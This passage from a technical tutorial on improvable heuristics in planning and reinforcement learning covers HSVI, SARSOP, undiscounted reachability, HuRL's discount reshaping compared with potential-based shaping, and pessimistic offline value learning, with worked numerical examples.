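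HSVI returns a policy that differs slightly from the greedy one. It finds the highest vector at the current belief and takes the action that produced that vector, so it needs no lookahead. The guarantee still holds because each vector came from a backup of an earlier lower bound, and the bound has only risen since. The backup under this policy is therefore never below the current bound. In the hidden machine example, this policy replaces the machine one period too late and earns 4.28.

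The guarantee on what the agent earns comes only from the lower bound. The upper bound guides the search and shows how much the planner might still gain. If it is loose, the policy may be much better than the planner can prove.

Planners that discard old vectors lose part of this guarantee. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2012), a 2005 paper, analyses a method that recomputes one vector for each belief in a fixed set. Only the standard regret bound applies to this method. Smith and Simmons note that a small change would make the value function improvable and remove the factor of 2/(1−γ) from that bound, but would require more vectors.

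### From RockSample to current solvers

To test HSVI, Smith and Simmons designed RockSample, a problem in which a rover moves on an n × n map with k rocks, each equally likely to be good or bad. The rover gets a reward of 10 for sampling a good rock, −10 for sampling a bad one, and 10 for leaving the map on the right. It knows where the rocks are but has only a noisy sensor to tell which are good, and the sensor becomes less accurate with distance.

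HSVI was compared with point-based value iteration, an earlier planner that keeps only a lower bound. On a RockSample problem with a 4 × 4 map and four rocks, HSVI took 23 seconds to reach a reward that the older method reached in about 2,000. On Tag, a pursuit problem with 870 states, HSVI took 39 seconds and the older method took 180,880. The two methods were about equally fast on smaller problems, where the time HSVI spends on its upper bound is harder to make up. The largest RockSample problem, a 7 × 7 map with eight rocks, had 12,545 states, ten times more than most test problems of the period. HSVI reached a reward of 15.1 there after nearly three hours. On the larger problems, its upper and lower bounds had not met when the runs ended.

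A year later the second version, HSVI2, passed that reward in about 6 seconds. Smith and Simmons estimated that this was more than 300 times faster, after allowing for a faster processor. The algorithm was largely the same, but HSVI2 skipped the zero entries in beliefs and vectors, replaced the linear programs for the upper bound with a quick approximation that errs on the high side, and started from tighter bounds. It could handle a 10 × 10 map with ten rocks, which has over 100,000 states.

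The next widely used solver, SARSOP, changed the sampling strategy to target beliefs near those an optimal policy would reach. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) explains that the set of all reachable beliefs grows much faster with depth than the set an optimal policy would reach. SARSOP also maintains both the lower and upper bounds.

The upper bound remains the harder of the two. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, illustrate why with a guessing problem. The agent earns 1 for naming which of two equally likely states it is in, or it can wait, which changes the state with probability 0.2 and reveals nothing. Its best option is to guess at once, for an expected reward of 0.5. If the planner assumes that the agent will see the state after one step, waiting looks better, and the upper bound at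 γ = 0.95 is 0.95. HSVI2 and SARSOP assume that the agent learns the state one step late, which gives a bound of 0.76. Krale and colleagues assume a two-step delay, which lowers the bound to 0.61.

Tighter starting bounds helped SARSOP on most of the larger problems tested, but not on the 7 × 7 RockSample with eight rocks, where those bounds take several minutes to compute. After an hour on that problem, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was still 14 or 15 percent of the lower bound, whichever starting bounds SARSOP used. The lower bound reached 20.9 within 20 minutes, so an agent could already rely on a value well above the 2004 figure of 15.1, assuming the two versions of the benchmark match.

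### Reaching a goal without a discount

Many planning problems end when the agent reaches a goal and have no natural discount. The improvability test is less reliable for these problems, as an example with one state shows. In each period the agent can "stay", which pays 0, or "finish", which pays 1 and ends the problem. The optimal value is 1. Suppose γ = 1 and the heuristic is 5. Staying has a backup of 0 + 5 = 5 and finishing has a backup of 1. The largest backup equals the heuristic, so the test passes, but the greedy agent stays forever and earns 0.

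At γ = 0.9, staying has a backup of 4.5, so the test fails with a violation of 0.5. The bound from the previous section then guarantees 5 − 0.5/0.1 = 0, which is exactly what the greedy agent earns. With a discount, only guesses of at most 1 pass the test, whereas any number passes without one.

The guarantee breaks when γ = 1 because repeated backups need not converge to the policy's value. After n backups under the greedy policy, the estimate equals the expected reward from n steps plus the heuristic value of the state the agent is then in. A discount γ < 1 multiplies the heuristic term by γ^n, so the term disappears as n grows. At γ = 1 it keeps its full weight, and an agent that stays forever is always 5 away from a reward it never collects.

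Hansen proved that with costs and no discount, acting greedily on an improvable heuristic J (one with TJ ≤ J) reaches the goal and costs at most J. This result, his Theorem 2, relies on three assumptions that rule out the failure above:

1. The goal is a state that the agent never leaves and where it pays nothing more.
2. At least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state.
3. Any policy that might never reach the goal has infinite cost from at least one state.

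For partially observed problems a fourth assumption is that the agent always recognises when it has reached the goal.

The third assumption matters most because it forces the greedy policy, whose cost is finite, to reach the goal, where J is 0 and no heuristic value is left over. A planner has to set J to 0 at the goal itself, because any value passes the test in a state that leads only to itself. In the one-state problem, the assumption fails because staying forever costs 0 rather than infinity. Adding a cost of 0.01 for each period of staying makes the assumption hold. The backup of staying then falls to 4.99, and again only guesses of at most 1 pass the test.

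Adding a discount instead can change which policy is best. Suppose reaching the goal costs 20 and waiting costs 1 per period. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever costs 10 in total, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Hansen gives this as one reason for leaving such problems undiscounted.

### When delay costs nothing

The third assumption fails in problems where the aim is to maximise the probability of ever reaching a target, with no penalty for delay. In these problems, a function that assigns probability 1 to every state equals its own backup, even if no policy can reach the target. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check that excludes such cases.

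Alongside the claimed probabilities x, the planner supplies a rank for each state, which bounds the number of steps on some path to the target. The path may use only actions whose backup of x is at least x in the current state. Every state with a positive claim must have a finite rank. Suppose "finish" reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to a dead end, while "stay" changes nothing. A claim of 0.9 passes the first check because staying has a backup of 0.9. It fails the second check because finishing has a backup of only 0.5, so the path may use only staying, which never reaches the target. A claim of 0.5 passes both checks. Both actions then have a backup of 0.5, and an agent that breaks the tie arbitrarily could stay forever, so the policy should follow the ranks.

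Chatterjee and colleagues also found that floating-point arithmetic often breaks the first check, because rounding can push a value just above its backup. They round down when computing lower bounds and test the final result with exact fractions. Checking results this way also exposed bugs in their planner.

HSVI needs its own changes in this setting. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) shows that at γ = 1 the permitted gap ε/γ^t no longer grows with depth, so a trial can cycle through the same beliefs forever. The upper bound can also get stuck, because beliefs in a loop can keep one another's values at 1. The lower bound avoids this problem because it starts from policies the agent could follow, so it never exceeds the true probability.

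Their version limits the depth of each trial and raises the limit over time. It also periodically resets the upper bounds inside the explored region to the lower bounds and rebuilds them from the region's edge. On one large grid problem, it bounded the best probability between 0.782 and 0.783 in 33 seconds. SARSOP with a discount of 0.95 returned an interval from 0.028 to 0.049 on the same problem, far below the true answer, because discounting shrinks the value of long paths. These changes don't always close the gap between the bounds. On the largest refuelling problem they tested, its bounds were still 0.328 and 0.999.

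## Shortening the horizon with a heuristic: discount reshaping

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no model to compute backups from, so it must learn from the transitions it experiences. It needs more of them when the discount is close to 1, because each action can then affect rewards far in the future. Cheng and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon. Their method, Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning (HuRL), uses a heuristic to shorten the horizon the agent has to learn over.

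### How the method works

HuRL takes a heuristic h, an ordinary learning algorithm and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts in the real environment and stores each transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s'.
2. It replaces each stored reward r with r + (1−λ)γh(s').
3. It runs the learning algorithm on the altered data with discount λγ instead of γ.
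4. It raises λ towards 1 and starts again with the new policy.

Steps 2 and 3 define a reshaped problem, which has the same states, actions and transitions as the original but a different reward and discount:

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1−λ)γ · E[h(s')], with discount λγ

The lower discount reduces the weight on future rewards, and the heuristic term stands in for what is lost. The reshaped problem is equivalent to one that continues after each step with probability λ and otherwise ends, with the agent receiving the heuristic value of the state it has just reached. When λ = 1, the problem never stops early, so it is the original problem. When λ = 0, it always stops after one step, and the best policy is the greedy policy with respect to h.

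In the cash-or-wait problem, the agent at A can take 1 immediately or wait for the 10 at B. With h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0, the greedy agent cashes. In the reshaped problem, cashing is still worth 1. Waiting earns no heuristic reward, since h(B) = 0, but the 10 at B is now discounted by 0.9λ, so waiting is worth 9λ. The learner waits when λ exceeds 1/9. At λ = 0.5, it learns the optimal policy with an effective horizon of 1.8 steps, compared with 10 in the original problem.

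Now suppose A has a third action, a detour to a state C, where the agent receives nothing and the episode ends. If h(C) = 20, the detour looks worth 0.9 × 20 × (1−λ) = 18(1−λ). This is more than 9λ when λ is below 2/3.

| λ | Effective horizon | Cash | Wait | Detour | Choice without the detour | Choice with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 18 | cash | detour |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 16.2 | cash | detour |
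| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1 | 4.5 | 9 | wait | detour |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1 | 6.3 | 5.4 | wait | wait |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 | wait | wait |

Both heuristics are wrong, but the low value at B does much less harm than the high value at C. The first heuristic is improvable and the second is not, because the largest backup at C is 0.

### Potential-based shaping keeps the discount

Potential-based reward shaping, an older method proposed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), also adds a heuristic to the reward but leaves the discount unchanged. Each move from s to s' earns an extra γh(s') − h(s). When we add up these extra rewards with discounting, every heuristic value after the first cancels, as in the performance difference lemma. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's value at s by exactly h(s), so the ranking of policies stays the same for any h.

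In the example, the move from A to C earns an extra 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17. Leaving C then adds −20, which is worth −18 from A. In total, the detour is worth −1, cashing 0 and waiting 8. Each is 1 less than its true value, so an agent that solves the shaped problem still chooses the best action despite the high guess at C. HuRL also adds a reward for moving to C, but no later reward cancels it.

Ng and colleagues also showed that, without further assumptions about the problem, any other change to the rewards except rescaling can alter which policy is optimal. So a method like HuRL needs a separate argument that its solution is good.

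But preserving the optimal policy does not make it easier to find. The shaped problem keeps the original discount, so the agent still has to learn how its actions affect distant rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) analyzed Q-learning, which learns a Q-value, an estimate of future reward, for each action in each state. He proved that shaping with h has the same effect as adding h to the initial Q-values and learning from the original rewards. Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates, and under the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically.

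The benefit of shaping therefore depends on the other initial values. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a 25 × 25 grid with V* itself as the heuristic, which makes the shaped reward 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. If the values start too high, the agent has to try every action to find out which is best. If they start too low, a bad action it has already tried can look better than a good one it has not.

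If h = V*, HuRL can set λ = 0, and the learner then only has to compare the immediate reshaped rewards of the actions in each state. Cheng and colleagues describe HuRL as a combination of shaping and a shorter horizon. Using the shaped reward r + γE[h(s')] − h(s) with discount λγ gives a problem that differs from HuRL's only by another potential-based term, so the two have the same optimal policies. HuRL's version has the practical advantage of keeping values on their original scale. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and h lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), all the reshaped values also lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ).

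### Improvability does not depend on λ

The backup of h is the same in the reshaped problem as in the original. Writing B̃ for the reshaped backup, we have

(B̃h)(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1−λ)γE[h(s')] + λγE[h(s')] = r(s,a) + γE[h(s')] = (Bh)(s,a)

A heuristic that is improvable in the original problem is therefore also improvable in the reshaped problem for every λ. By the basic guarantee, the optimal value Ṽ* in the reshaped problem satisfies Ṽ* ≥ h in every state.

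This alone does not settle what the agent earns, because Ṽ* includes heuristic rewards that the agent never receives. But one more step gives a real guarantee. If a is the best action at s in the reshaped problem, then

Ṽ*(s) = r(s,a) + γE[(1−λ)h(s') + λṼ*(s')] ≤ r(s,a) + γE[Ṽ*(s')]

The inequality holds because h ≤ Ṽ*. The right-hand side is a backup of Ṽ* in the original problem, so Ṽ* is improvable there. By the same proof as for greedy policies, an optimal policy for the reshaped problem has value at least Ṽ* in the original one. Solving the reshaped problem with an improvable heuristic h therefore produces another improvable heuristic, Ṽ*, that is at least as high as h everywhere.

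The new lower bound also rises with λ, because a larger λ replaces more of h with the higher Ṽ*. It equals Th when λ = 0 and V* when λ = 1. In the cash-or-wait problem with h(A) = 1 and h(B) = 0, the bound at A is the larger of 1 and 9λ.

The policy's actual value can still fall as λ rises. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the agent prefers the left branch at very small and very large discount factors, and the right branch in between. Suppose the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 5 two steps later, and the right branch gives 5 after one step. At γ = 0.9, the left branch has the higher value, 5.05 against 4.50. With h = 0, which is improvable here, the learner goes left at λ = 0.2, right at λ = 0.5 and left again at λ = 0.9. The lower bound at the fork rises from 1.16 to 2.25 to 4.28, but the policy's actual value falls from 5.05 to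 4.50 before returning to 5.05.

### Regret and bias

A learner with limited experience won't solve the reshaped problem exactly. Cheng and colleagues separate the resulting error from the error due to the heuristic. Let d₀ be the distribution of starting states, and let d^π be the average distribution of states that the agent visits under π, with step t weighted in proportion to γ^t. Writing V(d) for the average of V over a distribution d, their Theorem 4.1 states that for any policy π, heuristic h and λ,

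V*(d₀) − V^π(d₀) = Regret + Bias

Regret = λ(Ṽ*(d₀) − Ṽ^π(d₀)) + (1−λ)/(1−γ) · (Ṽ*(d^π) − Ṽ^π(d^π))

Bias = V*(d₀) − Ṽ*(d₀) + γ(1−λ)/(1−γ) · E[h(s') − Ṽ*(s')]

The expectation in the last line is over the next states s' reached from states drawn from d^π. Regret measures how far π is from optimal in the reshaped problem, and it is 0 if π is optimal there. Bias measures how much performance is lost by solving the reshaped problem instead of the original. At λ = 1 the two problems are identical, so the bias is 0. A smaller λ shortens the horizon, which makes regret easier to reduce with limited data but can increase the bias.

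In the detour example with λ = 0.5, the learner's policy is optimal in the reshaped problem, so its regret there is 0. The reshaped and original optimal values at A are both 9, so the first part of the bias is also 0. The second part is 0.45 × (20 − 0) = 9, which is all the reward the agent could have earned.

**Which errors in h matter.** Proposition 4.3 of the paper bounds the bias by two sums:

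Bias ≤ (1−λ)γ · ( E under π* of Σ (λγ)^(t−1) · (V*(s_t) − h(s_t)) + E under π of Σ γ^(t−1) · (h(s_t) − Ṽ*(s_t)) )

Both sums start at t = 1. The first counts underestimates only in states that the optimal policy visits, and it uses the shorter horizon. The second counts heuristic values above Ṽ* in states that the learner visits, and it uses the full horizon. At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.5, an underestimate of 1 in every state on the optimal path adds at most 0.98 to the bound, while an excess of 1 in every state that the learner visits can add up to 49.5. Excesses are also harder to rule out in advance, because the learner's path changes during training.

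If h is improvable, it never exceeds Ṽ*, so the second sum is never positive and we can drop it. The remaining bound depends only on how far h falls below V* along the optimal policy's path, so a heuristic can be far too low everywhere else without increasing it.

If we know only that h is within ε' of V* in every state, the proof of a corollary in the paper bounds the bias by 2(1−λ)γε'/(1−γ), which is the standard bound for greedy policies multiplied by 1−λ. The corollary itself states a much looser bound. At γ = 0.99, λ = 0.5 and ε' = 1, the bound from the proof is 99. If h is also improvable, the first sum alone limits the bias to 0.98.

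Theorem 4.1 also implies that adding a constant to h in every state changes neither regret nor bias. The sizes of the differences between states matter as well as their ordering, so Cheng and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that only the relative ordering matters. With h(C) = 5 instead of 20, C still has the highest value of the three states, but at λ = 0.5 the detour looks worth only 2.25 and the learner waits.

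**A lower bound for an imperfect learner.** The theorem has a further consequence that the paper does not state. If we substitute the definition of bias and cancel V*(d₀) from both sides, we get

V^π(d₀) = Ṽ*(d₀) − Regret + γ(1−λ)/(1−γ) · E[Ṽ*(s') − h(s')]

If h is improvable, the last term is never negative, and therefore

V^π(d₀) ≥ Ṽ*(d₀) − Regret ≥ h(d₀) − Regret

So the basic guarantee carries over to learning, minus the remaining regret. Early in training, the regret may be larger than any value guaranteed by h. The agent also can't compute the regret directly, because it doesn't know Ṽ*.

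The second term in the regret averages over all the states the agent visits, because a policy can be optimal from the starting state of the reshaped problem and still do badly in the real one. Suppose state B in the cash-or-wait problem has an extra action, "drop", which ends the episode with no reward. Let h(A) = 5, h(B) = 6 and λ = 0. The reshaped problem then ends after one step, so an agent that waits at A scores the maximum of 5.4 from there, whatever it would do at B. If it drops at B, it earns 0 in the real problem instead of 9. The first term in the regret is 0 because λ = 0, but the second is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

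Cheng and colleagues show that the regret equals the expected sum of γ^t times the action gap at step t, where the action gap is how far the chosen action falls short of the best one in the reshaped problem. The weights use γ, not λγ, so a learner with an action gap of δ at every step has a regret of δ/(1−γ). Reshaping can make the gaps easier to close, but those that remain still add up over the original horizon. The agent therefore has to keep collecting episodes of the original length, even though it learns with a lower discount. The base algorithm also has to learn good actions in all the states along these episodes, as Q-learning does.

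### Lowering the discount is the zero heuristic

Many practitioners train or plan with a lower discount than the one that defines the task. This is HuRL with h = 0. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this can improve the policy as well as reducing computation. When an agent estimates transition probabilities from data and then plans as if they were correct, a long horizon can lead it to exploit errors in the estimates, much as a flexible statistical model can fit noise.

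They explain this by counting the policies that could be optimal for some set of transitions when the rewards are fixed. At discount 0 there is only one, assuming no ties, because the transitions do not matter. The number never falls as the discount rises, and it eventually reaches at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be optimal at a high enough discount. A lower discount can therefore leave fewer policies to choose from, which is safer when there is little data.

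If rewards lie between 0 and R, and the agent plans with discount γ' instead of the true γ, Jiang and colleagues bound the loss by two terms. One comes from estimating the transitions and shrinks as γ' falls or the data grow. The other is the loss from planning with the wrong discount:

(γ − γ')/((1−γ)(1−γ')) · R

This second term equals HuRL's bias bound with h = 0 and γ' = λγ, if we use R/(1−γ) as the largest possible V*. The zero heuristic is improvable here because no reward is negative. In experiments on randomly generated problems with 10 states, 2 actions and a true discount of 0.99, planning with a lower discount often gave better policies, and the best discount tended to rise with more data. Lefebvre and Durand (2025) also report in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that a shorter horizon may help, especially when the agent cannot see the full state.

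However, lowering the discount can introduce a large bias. With γ = 0.99 and γ' = 0.9, the second term is 90R, and no policy can earn more than 100R. For an improvable heuristic within 5R of V*, the corresponding bias bound is 4.5R. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) notes that lowering the discount is not feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a distant goal. A reward 100 steps away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.003 percent at γ = 0.9.

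An improvable heuristic doesn't always help. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of ten states and γ = 0.9, where the best policy always moves right. Halving the discount with h = 0 gives a short-sighted policy. With that policy's true value as the heuristic, HuRL at λ = 0.5 still fails to find the best policy. The value of a policy that moves at random is lower at the starting state, but with this heuristic HuRL finds the best policy at λ = 0.5 or below. Both heuristics are improvable, since both are values of policies, but the second is more useful because its values rise and fall along the chain as V* does.

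### Heuristics computed at a different discount

A designer may also have a heuristic from an earlier project that used a smaller discount. Whether it stays improvable depends on its sign. Suppose V is the value of some policy π at discount γ', and the task has a larger discount γ. One backup under π at the new discount gives

r + γE[V(s')] = V(s) + (γ − γ')E[V(s')]

If V is never negative, this is at least V(s), so V remains improvable. The same argument works for any non-negative heuristic that is improvable at γ', with its greedy policy in place of π.

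A heuristic with negative values can fail the test. If every step has a reward of −1 and the problem never ends, every policy has a value of −10 at γ' = 0.9 but −100 at γ = 0.99. Backing up −10 at the larger discount gives −1 − 9.9 = −10.9, so the violation is 0.9. The bound for violations then guarantees only −10 − 0.9/0.01 = −100, which is exactly the agent's value. Tasks that penalize time or energy use often have negative values, so their heuristics need to be checked again whenever the discount goes up.

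### The 2021 experiments

Cheng and colleagues tested HuRL on five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm for continuous control. In the Reacher task, the reward was 0 when a robot arm's tip was at the target and −1 otherwise, and they used the hand-written heuristic based on distance. The other four tasks had frequent rewards, and for these they used the heuristics fitted to logged returns. The log for each task contained about 500,000 transitions from 50 intermediate SAC policies.

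They ran each method with 30 random seeds. The table gives the horizons implied by the settings they chose for HuRL in each task.

| Task | Original horizon (steps) | HuRL's initial horizon | λ during training | Result compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Reacher | 10 | 1.8 | constant | much faster |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 20 | constant | much faster |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 50 | constant | slightly faster |
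| Humanoid | 100 | 9 | rises to 1 | much faster |
| Swimmer | 1,000 | 20 | rises to 1 | faster, but perhaps to a worse policy |

On Reacher, SAC learned poorly both with and without potential-based shaping. On the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues also trained a policy to imitate the actions in the log. This policy performed poorly by itself but was a useful starting point for SAC, and HuRL started from it too. SAC performed worse with potential-based shaping than with the original rewards. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to shaping's effect on the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and partly to the unchanged horizon.

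To check that the heuristic itself mattered, they also ran HuRL with h = 0, which did no better than SAC with the imitation start. But in two of the four tasks, Hopper and Humanoid, the tuned settings for this control kept λ near 1 throughout, so it was nearly the same as SAC. The control still shows that shortening the horizon without a heuristic gave no benefit in tuning on those two tasks.

Another test on Hopper held λ constant at several values. Performance dropped with values above 0.98, which corresponds to a horizon of about 48 steps. This is good evidence that the shorter horizon caused the faster learning, at least on Hopper. In the theory, raising λ to 1 removes bias, but three of the five tasks kept λ constant below 1. HuRL did well on those tasks without ever training on the original problem.

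The comparisons favour HuRL because it received more tuning. Cheng and colleagues first tuned SAC and its discount for each task, then tuned two more settings for HuRL that control λ. The comparisons also don't count the earlier training that produced the heuristics for the four tasks with frequent rewards, although SAC had access to the same log through its imitation start.

They also tested HuRL on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which the agent sees only images and each episode has a new level. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the learning algorithm, with the same settings for every game, and the horizon started at 50 steps instead of 100. HuRL learned faster than PPO alone on half of the games and did about as well on most of the others.

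None of these results tests the theory of improvable heuristics. The heuristics for four of the MuJoCo tasks and for Procgen came from regression on the returns of many policies. This regression roughly averages the policies' values, and even an exact average of improvable heuristics may not be improvable. The Reacher heuristic comes closer to being improvable. At γ = 0.9, the backup for holding still satisfies the condition whenever the arm's tip is at least 0.09 simulator units from the target. At smaller distances, the tip has to move toward the target by up to about 0.009 units per step. The experiments do not examine whether the arm can do this from every position and speed.

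In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues test a more pessimistic heuristic. They trained a second neural network to recognise states like those in the log, and gave every unfamiliar state the lowest return in the data. This heuristic did slightly better than the ordinary regression on HalfCheetah and worse on Humanoid and Swimmer, though it still beat plain SAC. They note that it doesn't meet the conditions of their theory either. So the experiments support using a reasonable heuristic to shorten the horizon, but they don't show whether improvability explains the gains.

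### Later work

Researchers have since applied HuRL's reshaping to heuristics from large pretrained models. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) uses it with rewards from models that process both images and text. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) proposes it for heuristics from language models, and describes the reshaped problem's optimal policy as also optimal in the original. That is true if h = V* or λ = 1, but can fail otherwise, as in the detour example. A language model that overrates a dead end would have the same effect as h(C) = 20.

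Choosing λ also remains difficult. Cheng and colleagues suggest adjusting it during training according to the quality of the heuristic, but leave this to future work. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, surveys methods that change their extra rewards as the agent learns, and finds that how the speed of these changes relates to the stability of learning is still unresolved. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) tests a related approach, in which an agent is trained on the task reward plus a fixed multiple of a heuristic reward, and finds that the agent is sensitive to that multiple in every task selected for the test. The paper's alternative, which makes policy improvement a constraint, worked well over a wide range of multiples.

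The strongest recent evidence that long horizons impede learning comes from Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They trained agents on logged data from four difficult simulated robot tasks, with up to a billion transitions per task. All four standard methods they tried failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving several cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not fix the problem.

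Park and colleagues attribute much of the failure to errors that accumulate when an agent learns each value from its estimate of the next one. They isolated this effect in a simulated combination lock with between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start. One learner added a single real reward to its estimate of future rewards, while the other added up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. With 4,096 states, using 64 rewards shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 to 64. Both learners have the same optimal values, but the single-reward learner's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer.

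Using several real rewards before each estimate also improved results on the robot tasks. Unlike HuRL, this approach needs no heuristic and keeps the original discount, so h cannot bias it. But the extra rewards come from the logged actions, which may be poor. The lock experiment avoided this problem by giving the learners suitable data.

Some other methods ignore the distant future altogether. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers learning procedures whose objective depends only on fixed-length segments of an episode. In the cash-or-wait problem, an objective that counts only the first reward after A favours cashing, however much data the agent has. HuRL with a small λ has the same problem if h(B) = 0, and avoids it only if h(B) reflects enough of the 10 the agent can earn there.

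## Building an improvable heuristic from logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has a log of past transitions and cannot collect more. Without a model, it can't compute the optimal backup Th, so it can't check whether a heuristic h is improvable. It can only estimate backups from the log, and the estimates are least accurate for the actions that appear least often in the log. Pessimistic methods subtract enough from each estimated backup that the result is, with high probability, no higher than the true backup, which suffices to make h improvable.

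### Why plain value learning overestimates rare actions

The simplest way to learn values from a log is to replace each backup with an average. For each state s and action a, the agent averages r + γh(s') over the logged transitions and stores the result as Q(s,a). It then sets h(s) to the largest Q(s,a) in that state and repeats.

These averages may be too low as often as too high, but taking the maximum favors the ones that are too high. Suppose a state has ten actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of either 10 or 0. One action yields 10 half the time, and the log contains 10,000 tries of it. Each of the other nine yields 10 one time in five, and the log contains a single try of each. The chance that at least one of those nine tries yielded 10 is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent. If this happens, the agent estimates the state's value at 10 and chooses an action with an expected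 reward of 2 over one with an expected reward of 5.

The error then spreads because the backups of earlier states use the value of 10. An online agent would soon correct the mistake by trying the action again, but an offline agent cannot. Che (2025) points out in *A Tutorial* that the agent can therefore abandon the optimal policy even if the log covers it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call the underlying problem spurious correlation, which comes from thinly covered trajectories that carry no information about the optimal policy.

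### How large the penalty has to be

A pessimistic backup subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from the estimated backup, which we write as B̂:

Q(s,a) = (B̂h)(s,a) − Γ(s,a)

The penalty should be at least as large as the estimation error. Jin and colleagues describe it as the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped, so it discourages unfamiliar actions instead of encouraging them.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple penalty. If n independent samples lie in a range of width R, their average exceeds the true mean by at most R · √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For one fixed state-action pair with backups between 0 and 10, and 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), this is about 1.5 with 100 samples and 0.15 with 10,000. With one sample it is 15, which is more than the whole range, so the agent must use the lowest possible value, 0. In the example with ten actions, the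 frequently tried action has a Q-value of about 4.85 and the other nine have 0, so the agent correctly chooses the frequently tried action.

The penalty must be at least as large as the error for all pairs at once. If each of 10,000 pairs has a 1 percent chance of an error larger than its penalty, about 100 pairs could have such an error, and the maximum over actions tends to select them. Dividing δ by the number of pairs fixes this, by the union bound. Since δ appears inside a logarithm and a square root, the penalty rises by a factor of only 1.7 in this example.

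| Samples per pair | Penalty for one pair | Penalty for 10,000 pairs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.2 | 26.3 |
| 100 | 1.52 | 2.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

A harder problem is that h is learned from the same log. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen before looking at the samples, but a learned h may be high in some state because of lucky samples. One solution is to use a fresh batch of data for each round of backups. With 10,000 samples per pair split across 50 rounds, each round has 200 samples per pair, and the penalty needed for the bound to hold for all pairs and rounds at once is about 2.1.

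Another solution is to extend the union bound to every function h could be. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes the standard version of this argument for supervised learning, where the error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. With 1,000 states and 100 possible values in each, there are 100^1000 candidates, and the penalty at 10,000 samples is about 4.8, half the range of the backups. Researchers have therefore put a lot of work into sharper arguments.

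These calculations also assume that the logged transitions are independent. Jiang and Xie note that transitions from the same trajectory depend on each other, and that analyses have to either account for this or, as is standard, assume independence.

### From pessimistic backups to an improvable heuristic

Cheng and colleagues show in Proposition 4.5 that pessimistic backups produce an improvable heuristic. Let π' be any policy and Q any function of state-action pairs, and let h(s) be the average of Q(s,a) over the actions that π' takes in s. If Q(s,a) ≤ (Bh)(s,a) for every state and action, then h is improvable and h ≤ V^{π'} in every state.

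The proof is short:

1. Average both sides of Q(s,a) ≤ (Bh)(s,a) over the actions of π'. The left side becomes h(s) and the right side becomes (T_{π'}h)(s), so h ≤ T_{π'}h.
2. The best action has a backup at least as large as the average, so T_{π'}h ≤ Th. Therefore h ≤ Th, which means that h is improvable.
3. As in the proof of the basic guarantee, repeated backups under π' turn h ≤ T_{π'}h into h ≤ V^{π'}.

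The last step is especially useful offline, because acting greedily on h requires true backups, which the agent can't compute without a model. The agent can run π' without one, and the value of π' is at least h(s) in every state s. In most methods, π' takes the action with the largest Q(s,a).

The proof uses the inequality only after averaging over the actions of π'. Q may therefore exceed the backup for some actions, as long as Q's average under π' does not exceed the backup's average under π'.

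If the penalty is too small, the guarantee weakens gradually. Suppose the estimation error exceeds the penalty by at most ε at any state-action pair, so Q ≤ Bh + ε. Then one backup under π' lowers h by at most ε, and the bound for violations gives V^{π'} ≥ h − ε/(1−γ).

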